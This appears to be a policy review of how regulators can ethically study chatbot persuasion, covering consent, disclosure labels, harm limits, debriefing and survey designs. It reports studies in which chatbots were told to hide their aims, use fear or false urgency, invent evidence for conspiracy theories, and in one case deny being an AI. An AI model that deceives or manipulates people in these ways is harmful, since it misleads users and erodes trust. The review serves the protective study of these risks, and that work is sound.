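Warnings may matter less outside politics. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked people to choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted randomly selected titles. The share who chose a promoted book was 61.2% without a warning and 55.5% with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the standard errors of the two figures imply a 95% interval for the difference from a drop of about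 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1, so the study does not show that the warning left the result unchanged.

When Salvi and colleagues gave participants no warning and told the chatbot to hide its intent, only 40.7% of people chose a promoted book. The chatbot may have persuaded fewer people because it had to promote the books less openly. A regulator studying covert persuasion therefore has to decide both what researchers tell participants and what the chatbot may reveal.

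There is less evidence on how authorised deception affects results. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises the concern that participants will try to guess which part of the study is false, with unpredictable effects. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which psychologists threatened students with electric shocks that never came. Students who had heard that psychologists occasionally use deception reacted much like those who had not. This is reassuring, but hearing that deception sometimes happens is a weaker warning than hearing that it will happen in this study.

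In the study by Jones and colleagues, a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded students 48% of the time when nobody told them the correct answers, even though they had been warned about deception and had agreed to it. Every student received this warning, so the study cannot show how much it protected them.

Researchers may be able to disclose the study's purpose while withholding the chatbot's aim. In *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022) gave some people a false account of why they were doing coin-flip and die-roll tasks that tested honesty. Across two studies with over 2,000 participants, the false account did not change their behaviour. If persuasion studies work the same way, the regulator gains nothing by lying about its purpose. It could say truthfully that it is studying conversations with AI and withhold only the chatbot's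 instructions. Persuasion may be different, though, since telling people the study is about changing opinions could make them wary.

### Matching disclosure to the question

Labelling the chatbot as AI does little harm to a chat study, but telling participants the chatbot's aim changes what the study measures. It then measures how persuasive the chatbot is to people who have been warned, rather than to people who may not realise what it is doing.

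Suppose the regulator would act against disguised campaigns if a chatbot could shift support for the fare freeze by at least 10 points. If its ethics board insisted on the full intent card, the study might find a shift of 6.3 points, and the regulator would do nothing, even though the same chatbot might shift support by 12.6 points without the card.

The regulator could make the opposite mistake when deciding how to treat openly labelled campaigns. A study without disclosure would measure a shift of 12.6 points, and the regulator might ban campaign chatbots altogether, unaware that requiring them to state their purpose could cut the shift to 6.3. But if the rule required only an AI label, the study without disclosure would be a good guide, because the shift with that label was 13.1 points.

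Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told everyone that a campaign was behind the conversation, so even the 12.6 points do not measure the effect of a fully hidden campaign. The group without a disclosure card averaged about 4.6, above the midpoint, on a seven-point scale of awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A regulator worried about chatbots that pose as neutral assistants would need a study in which the chatbot poses as one.

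### Designs that ease the conflict

Researchers can ask everyone to consent to the full range of conditions before a computer assigns them to one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a quiz in which a partner tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers. They told quiz takers that the partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its input "may or may not be helpful". People followed an AI to the wrong answer 45.7% of the time and a human 35.4% of the time. The notice cannot by itself explain this gap, because both groups read the same words. But it may have lowered both figures by making people check the advice.

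For the rail-fare study, the form could say that the chatbot may give a balanced account or argue for one side, and that half the participants will get each version. Without those odds, participants might take "may" to mean that the one-sided version is unlikely. The results would then apply only to people willing to accept either version, who may differ from the general public.

The regulator could also leave time between consent and exposure, so that the warning is less fresh. In the study by Velez and colleagues, participants read about possible persuasion at the start of the first survey, and the persuasion went on for eight weeks, so the warning was weeks old for much of that time. Orchinik and Rand gave their warning shortly before the conversation. An older warning probably interferes less, but neither study compared different delays, so the regulator could test this by varying the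 delay at random. But people who have forgotten a warning cannot use it to decide whether to leave. Regular reminders of how to quit, without any mention of persuasion, would preserve some of that choice.

Randomly varying the disclosure, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, suits a regulator especially well because one study measures persuasion both with and without disclosure. The design needs more participants because each version requires its own group, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr needed about 500 people per group to estimate the label's effect to within about two points. It also leaves one group uninformed, so all participants must still agree beforehand that the researchers may withhold some details.

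Researchers can ask for consent again once participants know what happened. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat with a chatbot called Day for several weeks. The consent form disclosed that Day was an AI that mimicked human behaviour, but not the strategies it would use to steer conversations. The researchers revealed these strategies in stages during a final interview, debriefed everyone and let them withdraw their data.

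A right to withdraw is worth little unless participants are told how the study tried to influence them. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the researchers gave participants 14 days to request deletion of their data but never told them that the AI assistant had been instructed to argue that experts were exaggerating a flood risk. The researchers considered the harm small because the city and its flood barrier were fictional. Even if the harm was small, participants could not object to an instruction they didn't know about.

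Researchers also have to offer withdrawal before they share the data. Shen and colleagues told participants that they could withdraw their data at any point, but also that de-identified data would be shared with other researchers. Once others have copies, the original team may be unable to get them back.

Withdrawals can also bias the result. For example, 500 people might shift by an average of 12.6 points. If 50 of them, who each shifted by 40 points, are annoyed to learn why and withdraw, the average for the remaining 450 falls to 9.6 points. The regulator should set the withdrawal rules in advance and publish how many people left each group, so that readers can judge how much withdrawals could have changed the result.

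Participants can sometimes reconsider their decision as well as whether their data is used. Salvi and colleagues let people keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead, then offered the same choice again after revealing which books the chatbot had promoted. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points among people who had used an ordinary search page. The second choice let people change their decision and let the researchers measure how much of the influence remained after disclosure.

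### Is broad consent informed?

A critic could say that none of this is informed consent. Someone who accepts that a partner "may or may not be helpful" has not knowingly agreed to political persuasion. Someone who asks Shen and colleagues' chatbot for help with loneliness would probably want to know that it might be designed to make them dependent on it.

Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, argues that a debriefing cannot repair deception. After learning the truth, participants can forgive the researchers or withdraw their data, but they can no longer choose not to take part. Um also rejects the defence that most people would not mind. If a participant says she would have refused had she known, the researchers cannot answer her by saying that their guess about people in general was reasonable.

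Miller and colleagues concede that deception is incompatible with fully informed consent. They claim only that people who know a study will mislead them can still decide whether to accept it on those terms. This answers the complaint about debriefing well, because participants choose before the study rather than after it. The answer is weaker when the hidden part is something participants would not have imagined. An ethics committee can check the risks, but *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* points out that different people may have ethical, religious or personal concerns about different aspects of a study, and the committee may not learn of these without asking them.

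Broad wording also does not excuse every falsehood. When a participant asked Yun and colleagues' chatbot, Day, how an AI could eat pizza, it replied that it was not an AI. The participant had agreed to talk to an AI that mimicked people, but a flat denial to a sincere question could make her doubt what the researchers had told her. The regulator can avoid this by instructing its chatbot never to deny being an AI. This should do little harm to the experiment, since nearly everyone in a chat seems to know already that they are talking to one.

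To decide whether participants should be told the chatbot's aim, the regulator could describe the whole study to a separate group from the same population and ask whether they would take part. If almost everyone would, broad consent is easier to defend, although a few participants may still be enrolled in a study they would have refused. If a fifth would refuse because the chatbot argues for a political policy without disclosing it, the consent form should mention that possibility, even if the warning lowers the measured effect.

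## Limits on harm and correcting what participants were led to believe

People who freely agree to an influence experiment can still leave it with a false belief or less money. For example, a public health agency might want to know whether a chatbot could talk parents out of vaccinating their children against measles. If it can, the experiment will make some parents hesitate to vaccinate. The agency can limit this harm when it designs the study and try to undo the chatbot's influence afterwards. Corrections do not always work, so the agency should not count on them to make a dangerous design safe.

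### What the chatbot argues

The agency could avoid the topic of measles by inventing a product. Akbulut and colleagues tested health advice using food supplements that do not exist, so nobody could buy one because of the study. But parents have heard about measles vaccines for years, so their reaction to an unknown supplement may be a poor guide to how easily someone could change their minds about vaccination.

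The agency could also have the chatbot argue for vaccination and assume that it would be about as persuasive arguing against it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this assumption. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. In the first study, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these shifts was small enough to be due to chance.

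The two directions differed more in other ways. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. In a later study with several models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than Gemini 3 Pro (23.2 points versus 16.1) but lowered it less (17.1 versus 25.3). An agency that tested only the harmless direction, lowering belief, might have wrongly concluded that Gemini was the greater concern, although the estimates for single models are rough.

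Researchers can also limit harm through their choice of participants. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their belief in the theory between 25 and 75, so they did not try to convert firm sceptics. The health agency could recruit adults without young children, who have no vaccination decision to get wrong, though the results would again be less relevant to parents.

### Exposure, monitoring and stopping

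The simplest limit on exposure is a time limit. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with a chatbot about feminism for at most 12 minutes. Costello and colleagues ended each conversation after the participant's tenth message and displayed an exit button after the second. The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues could not use such limits because its purpose was to study the effects of repeated exposure.

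Excluding vulnerable people is difficult because those who are easiest to persuade are not always those whom persuasion would hurt most. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while age and political identity made no reliable difference. An age limit would therefore not have removed the most persuadable participants. Someone with severe depression may be no easier to persuade than anyone else, but could suffer far more if persuaded that treatment is useless. An agency can screen out people with such conditions, but its results will then not cover some of the people it most needs to protect.

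In a pilot on social media and mental health, Velez and colleagues instructed their chatbot to stop advocating entirely if a user expressed distress, to point the user to help, and never to discourage anyone from seeking professional care. They also set up automatic alerts so that the research team could respond to sensitive or unsafe exchanges. Their persuasion group alone had 92,308 conversations, far more than a team could read as they happened.

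Such alerts suit emergencies. They would probably miss a parent who calmly decides against a vaccine, unless the agency also set the system to flag statements such as "I'm going to cancel the appointment". Participants should know beforehand that a researcher may read what they write.

A stopping rule sets out in advance which events will pause or end a study. Velez and colleagues describe no such rule, although they asked participants about universal basic income every week and so had the data to apply one. After five weeks, only a third of the persuasion group had come across the topic, so the researchers increased exposure by adding an economics story and suggested conversation topics to the platform. By the end, 60% had encountered it. This was a reasonable way to save the experiment, and the researchers reported it openly, but a study plan should state who may approve an increase in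 exposure partway through, as well as who may stop the study.

For the vaccine study, the agency could set one stopping rule for individuals and another for the whole study. The chatbot would stop arguing and hand the conversation to a nurse as soon as a parent mentioned an appointment in the next few days. The agency would pause the study if any weekly survey showed participants' willingness to vaccinate more than five points below the comparison group's. Someone outside the research team should apply the second rule, since the researchers have an interest in finishing. Studies that stop early for this reason tend to overstate the effect, because chance variation in the data can trigger the rule. The agency should mention this when it reports the result.

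### Small stakes in place of real harm

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot could ruin people financially by letting it do so. Akbulut and colleagues, who tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, therefore gave their 10,101 participants small decisions that appeared to have real consequences. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

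Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model or turned over information cards, and gave their view again. The model and the cards both favoured one side. What came next depended on the subject:

- In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and give up some of a $3 bonus to a campaigning charity. The policies were real but the charity was not.
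- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then stake a $1 bonus on their choice, believing that it might double or halve.
- In the health studies, they chose between two supplements and could trade their bonus for a few days' supply.

The policy bonus was £3 and the finance bonus £1 in Britain, while both were 180 rupees, or roughly $2, in India. No investment took place, and the researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window, which might have let them find out that the charities were fictitious.

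The researchers gave the model one of two sets of instructions. They told the steered model to pursue a hidden goal with particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The unsteered model also had a hidden goal, but they did not tell it to use such tactics, and they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the steered model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the unsteered model's.

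| Subject | Change in belief, compared with cards | Willingness to act | Use of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs | Both versions led more people to sign | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs; the steered version strengthened more of them | No significant difference in requests for financial advice | Both versions led more people to invest |
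| Health | The steered version reversed more beliefs; the unsteered version strengthened fewer | No significant difference in requests for health advice | No significant difference |

The steered version often did no better than the unsteered one. This is useful for an ethics board because it suggests that researchers can leave out instructions to manipulate and still learn a good deal about how much a model changes people's minds. They would learn less on health topics, where the steered version reversed more beliefs.

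The weak health results do not show that people are safe from bad medical advice. The cards in those studies, presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, which made it harder for the model to outperform them. Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that the model's built-in caution about health made it duller to talk to. Results also varied by country, with those from India differing significantly from those from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Governments should therefore be wary of relying on risk estimates from other countries.

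The result of an experiment with $1 at stake is neither a minimum nor a maximum for serious harm, such as the loss of someone's life savings. Even small changes in the stakes can make a large difference. When Salvi and colleagues piloted their e-book study, almost everyone took the money if the alternative to the book was $2, but about 35% kept the book if it was $1. People presumably take more care with their savings than with a bonus and have time to ask a relative, which makes the experiment overstate the danger. But a real fraudster can work on a victim for weeks and choose victims who are lonely or confused, which makes the experiment understate it.

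Experiments with small stakes are better for comparing models than for predicting influence over larger sums. If one model persuades twice as many people as another to stake a bonus, an agency has reason to examine the first model more closely. The agency could also vary the bonus at random, from £1 to £20, and see whether the chatbot's influence shrinks as the stakes rise. If it shrinks quickly, the agency has no basis for applying the result to larger sums.

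Akbulut and colleagues also argue that a small harm to each person can add up to a large one for society. This is a good argument for vaccination, where a slight fall in uptake can matter. It does not help a regulator decide whether a chatbot is likely to cause any one person the significant harm that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires for a ban.

At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. The quiz is a sensible safeguard, since many people would otherwise click past the text. But the researchers measured beliefs only before this debriefing, so they know whether people understood the explanation but not whether it changed their views back. This hardly matters for the fictional fund, but it matters more for the policies, since participants will keep hearing about those after the study.

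### When the chatbot argues for something false

Costello and colleagues took a greater risk, because most of the conspiracy theories in their study were false and already existed outside it. Participants read a consent form that warned of possible inaccuracies, then described a theory they were unsure about. One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the chatbot supplied invented evidence for this, the participant put the chance at 99%.

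Everyone whose chatbot had argued for a theory then went through a two-stage correction. First, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they had probably seen some. Then they talked to a new chatbot, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions and rebutted each false claim. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. On average, belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

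This is one of the strongest results for any debriefing, but it has limits. The researchers took the last rating straight after the correction and never contacted participants again. People who have just confirmed that they saw false claims may also feel obliged to give a low rating, although Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this problem is small in online experiments. An average can also hide people for whom the correction did not work. The misleading chatbot also increased trust in AI and, in an exploratory analysis, belief in other conspiracy theories, but the researchers did not measure either of these again after the correction.

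The same method would not suit a political opinion either. A correction that leaves people more sceptical of a false theory than they were before is welcome. But if a government's chatbot argues for a tax and the correction leaves people more hostile to the tax than they were at the start, the government has influenced them twice. Researchers can correct a false claim about what the tax would cost, but they cannot tell participants which opinion of it is right.

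An agency can reduce the need for correction by requiring the chatbot to be truthful. Costello and colleagues tried this in their third study by telling the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the three studies that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
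|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard (814 people) | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be truthful (818 people) | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the model's ability to mislead by about two-thirds and left its ability to correct roughly the same. The drop was partly because in 14.8% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction. The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited each group separately and did not register the third study in advance.

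Belief still rose by 4.6 points when the chatbot was required to be truthful, so the requirement did not make it harmless. A chatbot can mislead people with accurate facts if it leaves out the ones that point the other way. The requirement also means that the experiment measures the effect of an honest but one-sided campaign. An agency that wants to know what a dishonest campaign could achieve has to let the chatbot lie and then rely on correcting participants' beliefs afterward.

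The researchers protected outsiders in their fourth study by asking people to write mock social media posts instead of real ones. When the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, the share of people who said they would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the chatbot argued for a theory, no model produced a statistically significant rise in that share, even though three of the four models clearly raised belief. A change in belief is therefore a poor guide to what people will say in public. But the study measured only stated intentions, a weakness the researchers accepted to avoid spreading conspiracy theories themselves.

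### Effects that outlast the study

Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot with 4,423 people for about a week in July 2026. Whenever social media came up, the chatbot either argued that social media was good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss the subject, so these chats were closer to open conversations than to the rare asides in the main study.

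The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot. Three weeks later, when the instructions were no longer in place, the difference was still 0.10. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth week to the eighth, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

People who had talked to the one-sided chatbot were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, and this change in belief lasted longer than the others. The gap was 0.19 standard deviations at first and stayed at about 0.1 from the third week to the eighth. This is small, and the researchers asked five questions in seven surveys without registering the analysis in advance, so chance could explain an isolated result. But the gap was in the same direction every time. A parent left thinking that scientists are divided may still act on that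 belief long after forgetting the conversation.

The researchers' account of their ethics procedures covers consent and the alert system but does not mention a debriefing on either social media or universal basic income. Many people in the pilot were about to enter the main experiment, and debriefing them straight after the pilot would have put them on their guard. That would justify waiting until the final survey at the end of September, but not omitting the debriefing.

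The researchers had also planned another survey four weeks after the final one, but cancelled it because eight weeks of stealth persuasion had so little effect. But some participants had just had one openly persuasive conversation, which changed their attitudes about ten times as much as the stealth persuasion did. The cancelled survey would have shown how long that change lasted. When a follow-up is partly meant to check for harm, researchers should commit to it whatever the main result.

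### Does debriefing work?

Um lists four purposes of debriefing: removing false beliefs, easing distress, justifying the deception, and letting people withdraw their data. A well-written page can do the last two. Removing a false belief is harder because of the continued influence effect, in which a claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after it has been retracted. According to research reviewed in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a retraction works better if it replaces the claim with another explanation. If a chatbot has blamed a child's illness on a vaccine, the agency should say that the vaccine did not cause the illness and explain what did.

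In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) tested whether debriefing corrects false beliefs about harmless details. They showed students a video of a theft, then asked leading questions implying that a woman's grey jacket was red and that the thief took a camera, when he took a wallet. About a week later, some students who had received an ordinary debriefing still gave the false answers. In a second study with 439 people, a fuller debriefing that named and described each false detail eliminated the effect.

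Political claims are harder to correct. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed people false claims about COVID-19 and measured vaccine hesitancy before or after a standard debriefing. The claims raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points before the debriefing and by 8.4 points after it. The debriefing may have removed about 40% of the effect, but the 5.9-point difference was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have removed none of it. Standard debriefings worked better on trivial myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

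Clayton and colleagues, one of whom also co-authored the eight-week field experiment, then designed a stronger debriefing. Participants read a detailed fact-check right after the researchers measured their beliefs, and had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for the purpose of research. This improved accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Participants may not have meant their new answers, because they had just clicked "I affirm" and knew which answer the researchers wanted. The researchers had not yet tested this, or whether the change lasted.

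In May 2020, Greene and Murphy (*Debriefing works*, 2023) showed readers of an Irish news site invented stories about the pandemic, including one about a vaccine maker hiding complications. They then presented each story again with an explanation of why it was untrue. When 1,547 people answered further questions a week later, average belief in the stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 on a 100-point scale, and having seen a story no longer pushed people towards the behaviour it encouraged.

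Some influence survived the first debriefing. People were more likely to say they remembered a false story from outside the study if the study had shown it to them the week before. After a second debriefing, 11.5% still remembered and believed a story linking the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to the data firm Cambridge Analytica. Only about 41% of the original participants completed the follow-up, and they may have accepted the first correction more readily than those who didn't return. Greene and Murphy also note that fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported a debriefing that addressed the specific falsehoods.

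A longer follow-up, *Fool me twice*, contacted 630 people six months after they had seen made-up political stories and been debriefed. They were less likely than 474 new recruits to say they remembered those stories. This is reassuring about lasting harm, but as Greene and Murphy point out, the misinformation might have influenced people in the meantime and simply faded by six months.

Corrections also fade. The effect of a fact-check weakens after about five to seven days, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*. A study that checks its participants after a week could therefore measure the correction when it is still near its strongest. Reminders to think about accuracy made corrections last longer in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), so an agency could send participants a short reminder a week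 after the debriefing.

Debriefing can also cause harm. *Unringing the bell*, a study of false memories, warns that people who learn they were deceived may feel foolish or betrayed and may lose trust in science. This is a serious risk for a health agency, since a parent who learns that the agency's chatbot lied about vaccines may stop believing the agency's real advice. Debriefers should explain why the study needed the deception and give participants someone to talk to. After a chatbot gave people false health information in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), the researchers listed the inaccurate statements, supplied reading on nutrition and took questions.

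An agency may need to debrief its comparison group as well as its persuasion group, because a chatbot meant to be neutral can still shift people's views. Frantzi and colleagues gave one version of their chatbot no position on feminism, and people who talked to it still moved in a pro-feminist direction. The researchers told participants about the chatbots' instructions and warned them that such models can be inaccurate.

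### Measuring whether the correction worked

The most direct test of debriefing would be to debrief some participants, leave the rest uncorrected and compare them later. Greenspan and Loftus could do this because misremembering the colour of a jacket does no harm. Greene and Murphy refused to do it with false stories about COVID-19. Instead, they wrote four false stories and showed each person two, picked at random. Everyone saw all four at the follow-up, so the researchers could compare people who had already seen a story with people who had not, without leaving anyone uncorrected.

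The vaccine study could use the same design. The agency would write four false claims, and the chatbot would use two of them with each participant. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. Participants rate all four claims before the conversation and again straight after it.
2. The agency corrects the two claims that each person heard, with an explanation of what is true and a chance to ask questions.
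3. Participants rate all four claims again, and say whether they intend to vaccinate.
4. A computer assigns each person at random to a follow-up after one week or after six weeks, with the same questions.
5. The agency corrects all four claims at the end of the follow-up, because the questions will have repeated them.

The test should measure intentions because a correction can change what people think is true without changing what they plan to do. *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have focused too much on how accurate people think claims are, and too little on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Each person gets only one follow-up because it ends with another correction, which would distort any later measurement.

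Suppose the average ratings for one claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), came out like this:

| When | Heard the claim | Did not hear it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After the conversation | 42 | 31 | 11 |
| After the debriefing | 26 | 28 | −2 |
| Six weeks later | 34 | 30 | 4 |

If the agency had stopped measuring on the first day, it would have concluded that the correction more than reversed the original effect. Six weeks later, over a third of that effect had returned.

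The agency should decide beforehand how large a remaining difference it will accept, and use an equivalence test to check whether the true difference is smaller. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 1,000 people at the six-week follow-up, an estimated difference of 1 point has a 90% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 2.8. With a limit of 3 points, that result would pass because the whole interval is within the limit. The 4-point difference in the table would fail, and the agency would have to write to everyone who had heard the claim.

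A correction can look more effective than it was when some participants drop out before the follow-up. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) retested people's misconceptions after ten days and two months. At two months, 20.0% of one group were missing, compared with 8.0% of another. Researchers can give more weight to participants who resemble those missing, and this can change the conclusion. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that one conversation lowered belief in other conspiracy theories by 3.3 points a month later. With this weighting, the estimate fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. Weighting doesn't correct what the missing participants believe, so the agency should send the final correction to everyone who took part, including those who never answered the follow-up.

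## What survey experiments measure

Researchers can more easily obtain consent, keep exposure short and debrief participants promptly in a questionnaire than in everyday life. Survey experiments can also measure small effects precisely, but they measure something narrower than how far AI will change public opinion.

### The standard design

An energy ministry might want to know how far a chatbot could turn people against onshore wind farms. It could follow the procedure that Hackenburg and colleagues used in AISI's experiments with 76,977 people:

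1. Participants pass a short writing test, read a consent form and give basic details such as their age.
2. They rate three statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explain their view in writing.
3. A computer assigns most of them to a chatbot that argues for one side, and the rest to a comparison group. In AISI's later studies, that group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.
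4. The conversation lasts between two and ten exchanges.
5. Participants rate the same statements again, and the researchers debrief them.

The researchers then compare the two groups' final ratings. Using the first ratings as well makes this comparison much more precise, because final ratings mostly reflect opinions that people already held. For example, the final ratings might have an SD of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 with the first ones. The ministry would then need about 2,450 people per group without the first ratings, or about 880 with them, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two chatbots.

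The first ratings cannot replace the comparison group. Orchinik and Rand had their chatbots argue against each participant's initial view, unless it was near the middle of the scale. Someone who happened to give an unusually high first rating would tend to give a lower one the second time even without a chatbot, and the chatbot would seem to have caused the drop. Orchinik and Rand therefore caution that the average change in their studies is not a clean estimate of persuasion, although the difference between people who saw a warning and people who did not is.

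Asking for opinions first could also affect the result, for instance if people try to appear consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed this concern after six experiments, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that all six used convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. The ministry could check for this effect by skipping the first ratings for a random fifth of its participants.

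### The effect of a conversation that takes place

Each participant has two possible final ratings, one after a persuasive conversation and one after a neutral one. The difference between them is the persuasive conversation's effect on that person. Researchers can observe only one of these ratings for each person, but random assignment lets them estimate the average difference. Velez and colleagues write that such studies measure how persuasive a chatbot is "conditional on a persuasive conversation taking place". The studies do not measure how many people would have that conversation.

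To forecast a change in public opinion, the ministry would have to multiply the effect by the share of people who would talk to such a chatbot. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 2% of the public would have one, average opinion moves by 0.2 points, assuming those people respond as the participants did.

The estimate also depends on whether the chatbot argues for or against each person's existing view. In AISI's 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each participant's view, so their result for a single conversation cannot be compared directly with an average that includes people who already agreed.

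### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports AISI's three experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The four commercial models in the last experiment moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

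Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to rely on facts and evidence made it up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and personal information mattered less. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and giving it information about the participant added less than one. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, which Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to differences in their later training. A regulator that monitored only the largest models would therefore miss much of the risk.

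The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

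These false claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly, rather than the reason people changed their minds. One model did not become significantly more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, persuasiveness also did not rise with the number of false claims once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

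### AI against expert persuaders

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The first three of their four studies covered ten British policy issues, which the debaters had chosen as the ones they could argue best. The best human persuaders could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with a neutral chat |
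|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
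| AI models | Instructed to provide information | 13.9 points (first two studies) |

The format favoured AI in some ways. The human persuaders had to type every message, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. They were also strangers to the participants, whereas much real persuasion happens between people who know each other. The results do not show that AI would be more persuasive than a good canvasser talking to people in person.

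The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Many may have guessed, because the AI answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Knowing would probably have made little difference, as with AI labels. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* no difference in a chatbot's effect when it introduced itself as a human rather than an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a similar result for 955 people.

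The fourth study measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new bonus and detected no effect of either conversation on their donations.

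### Do changed opinions predict action?

A government usually cares about opinions because they may affect what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both opinions and actions in two studies of political action, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Participants counted as having signed a petition only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form. A persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, it also led people to give about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

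The researchers then asked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, and found no evidence that they did. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, respectively), so a moderate link remains possible.

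Other results suggest that the two effects differ. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight for getting signatures. Conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. An agency that measured only opinions would miss a chatbot that got existing supporters to act.

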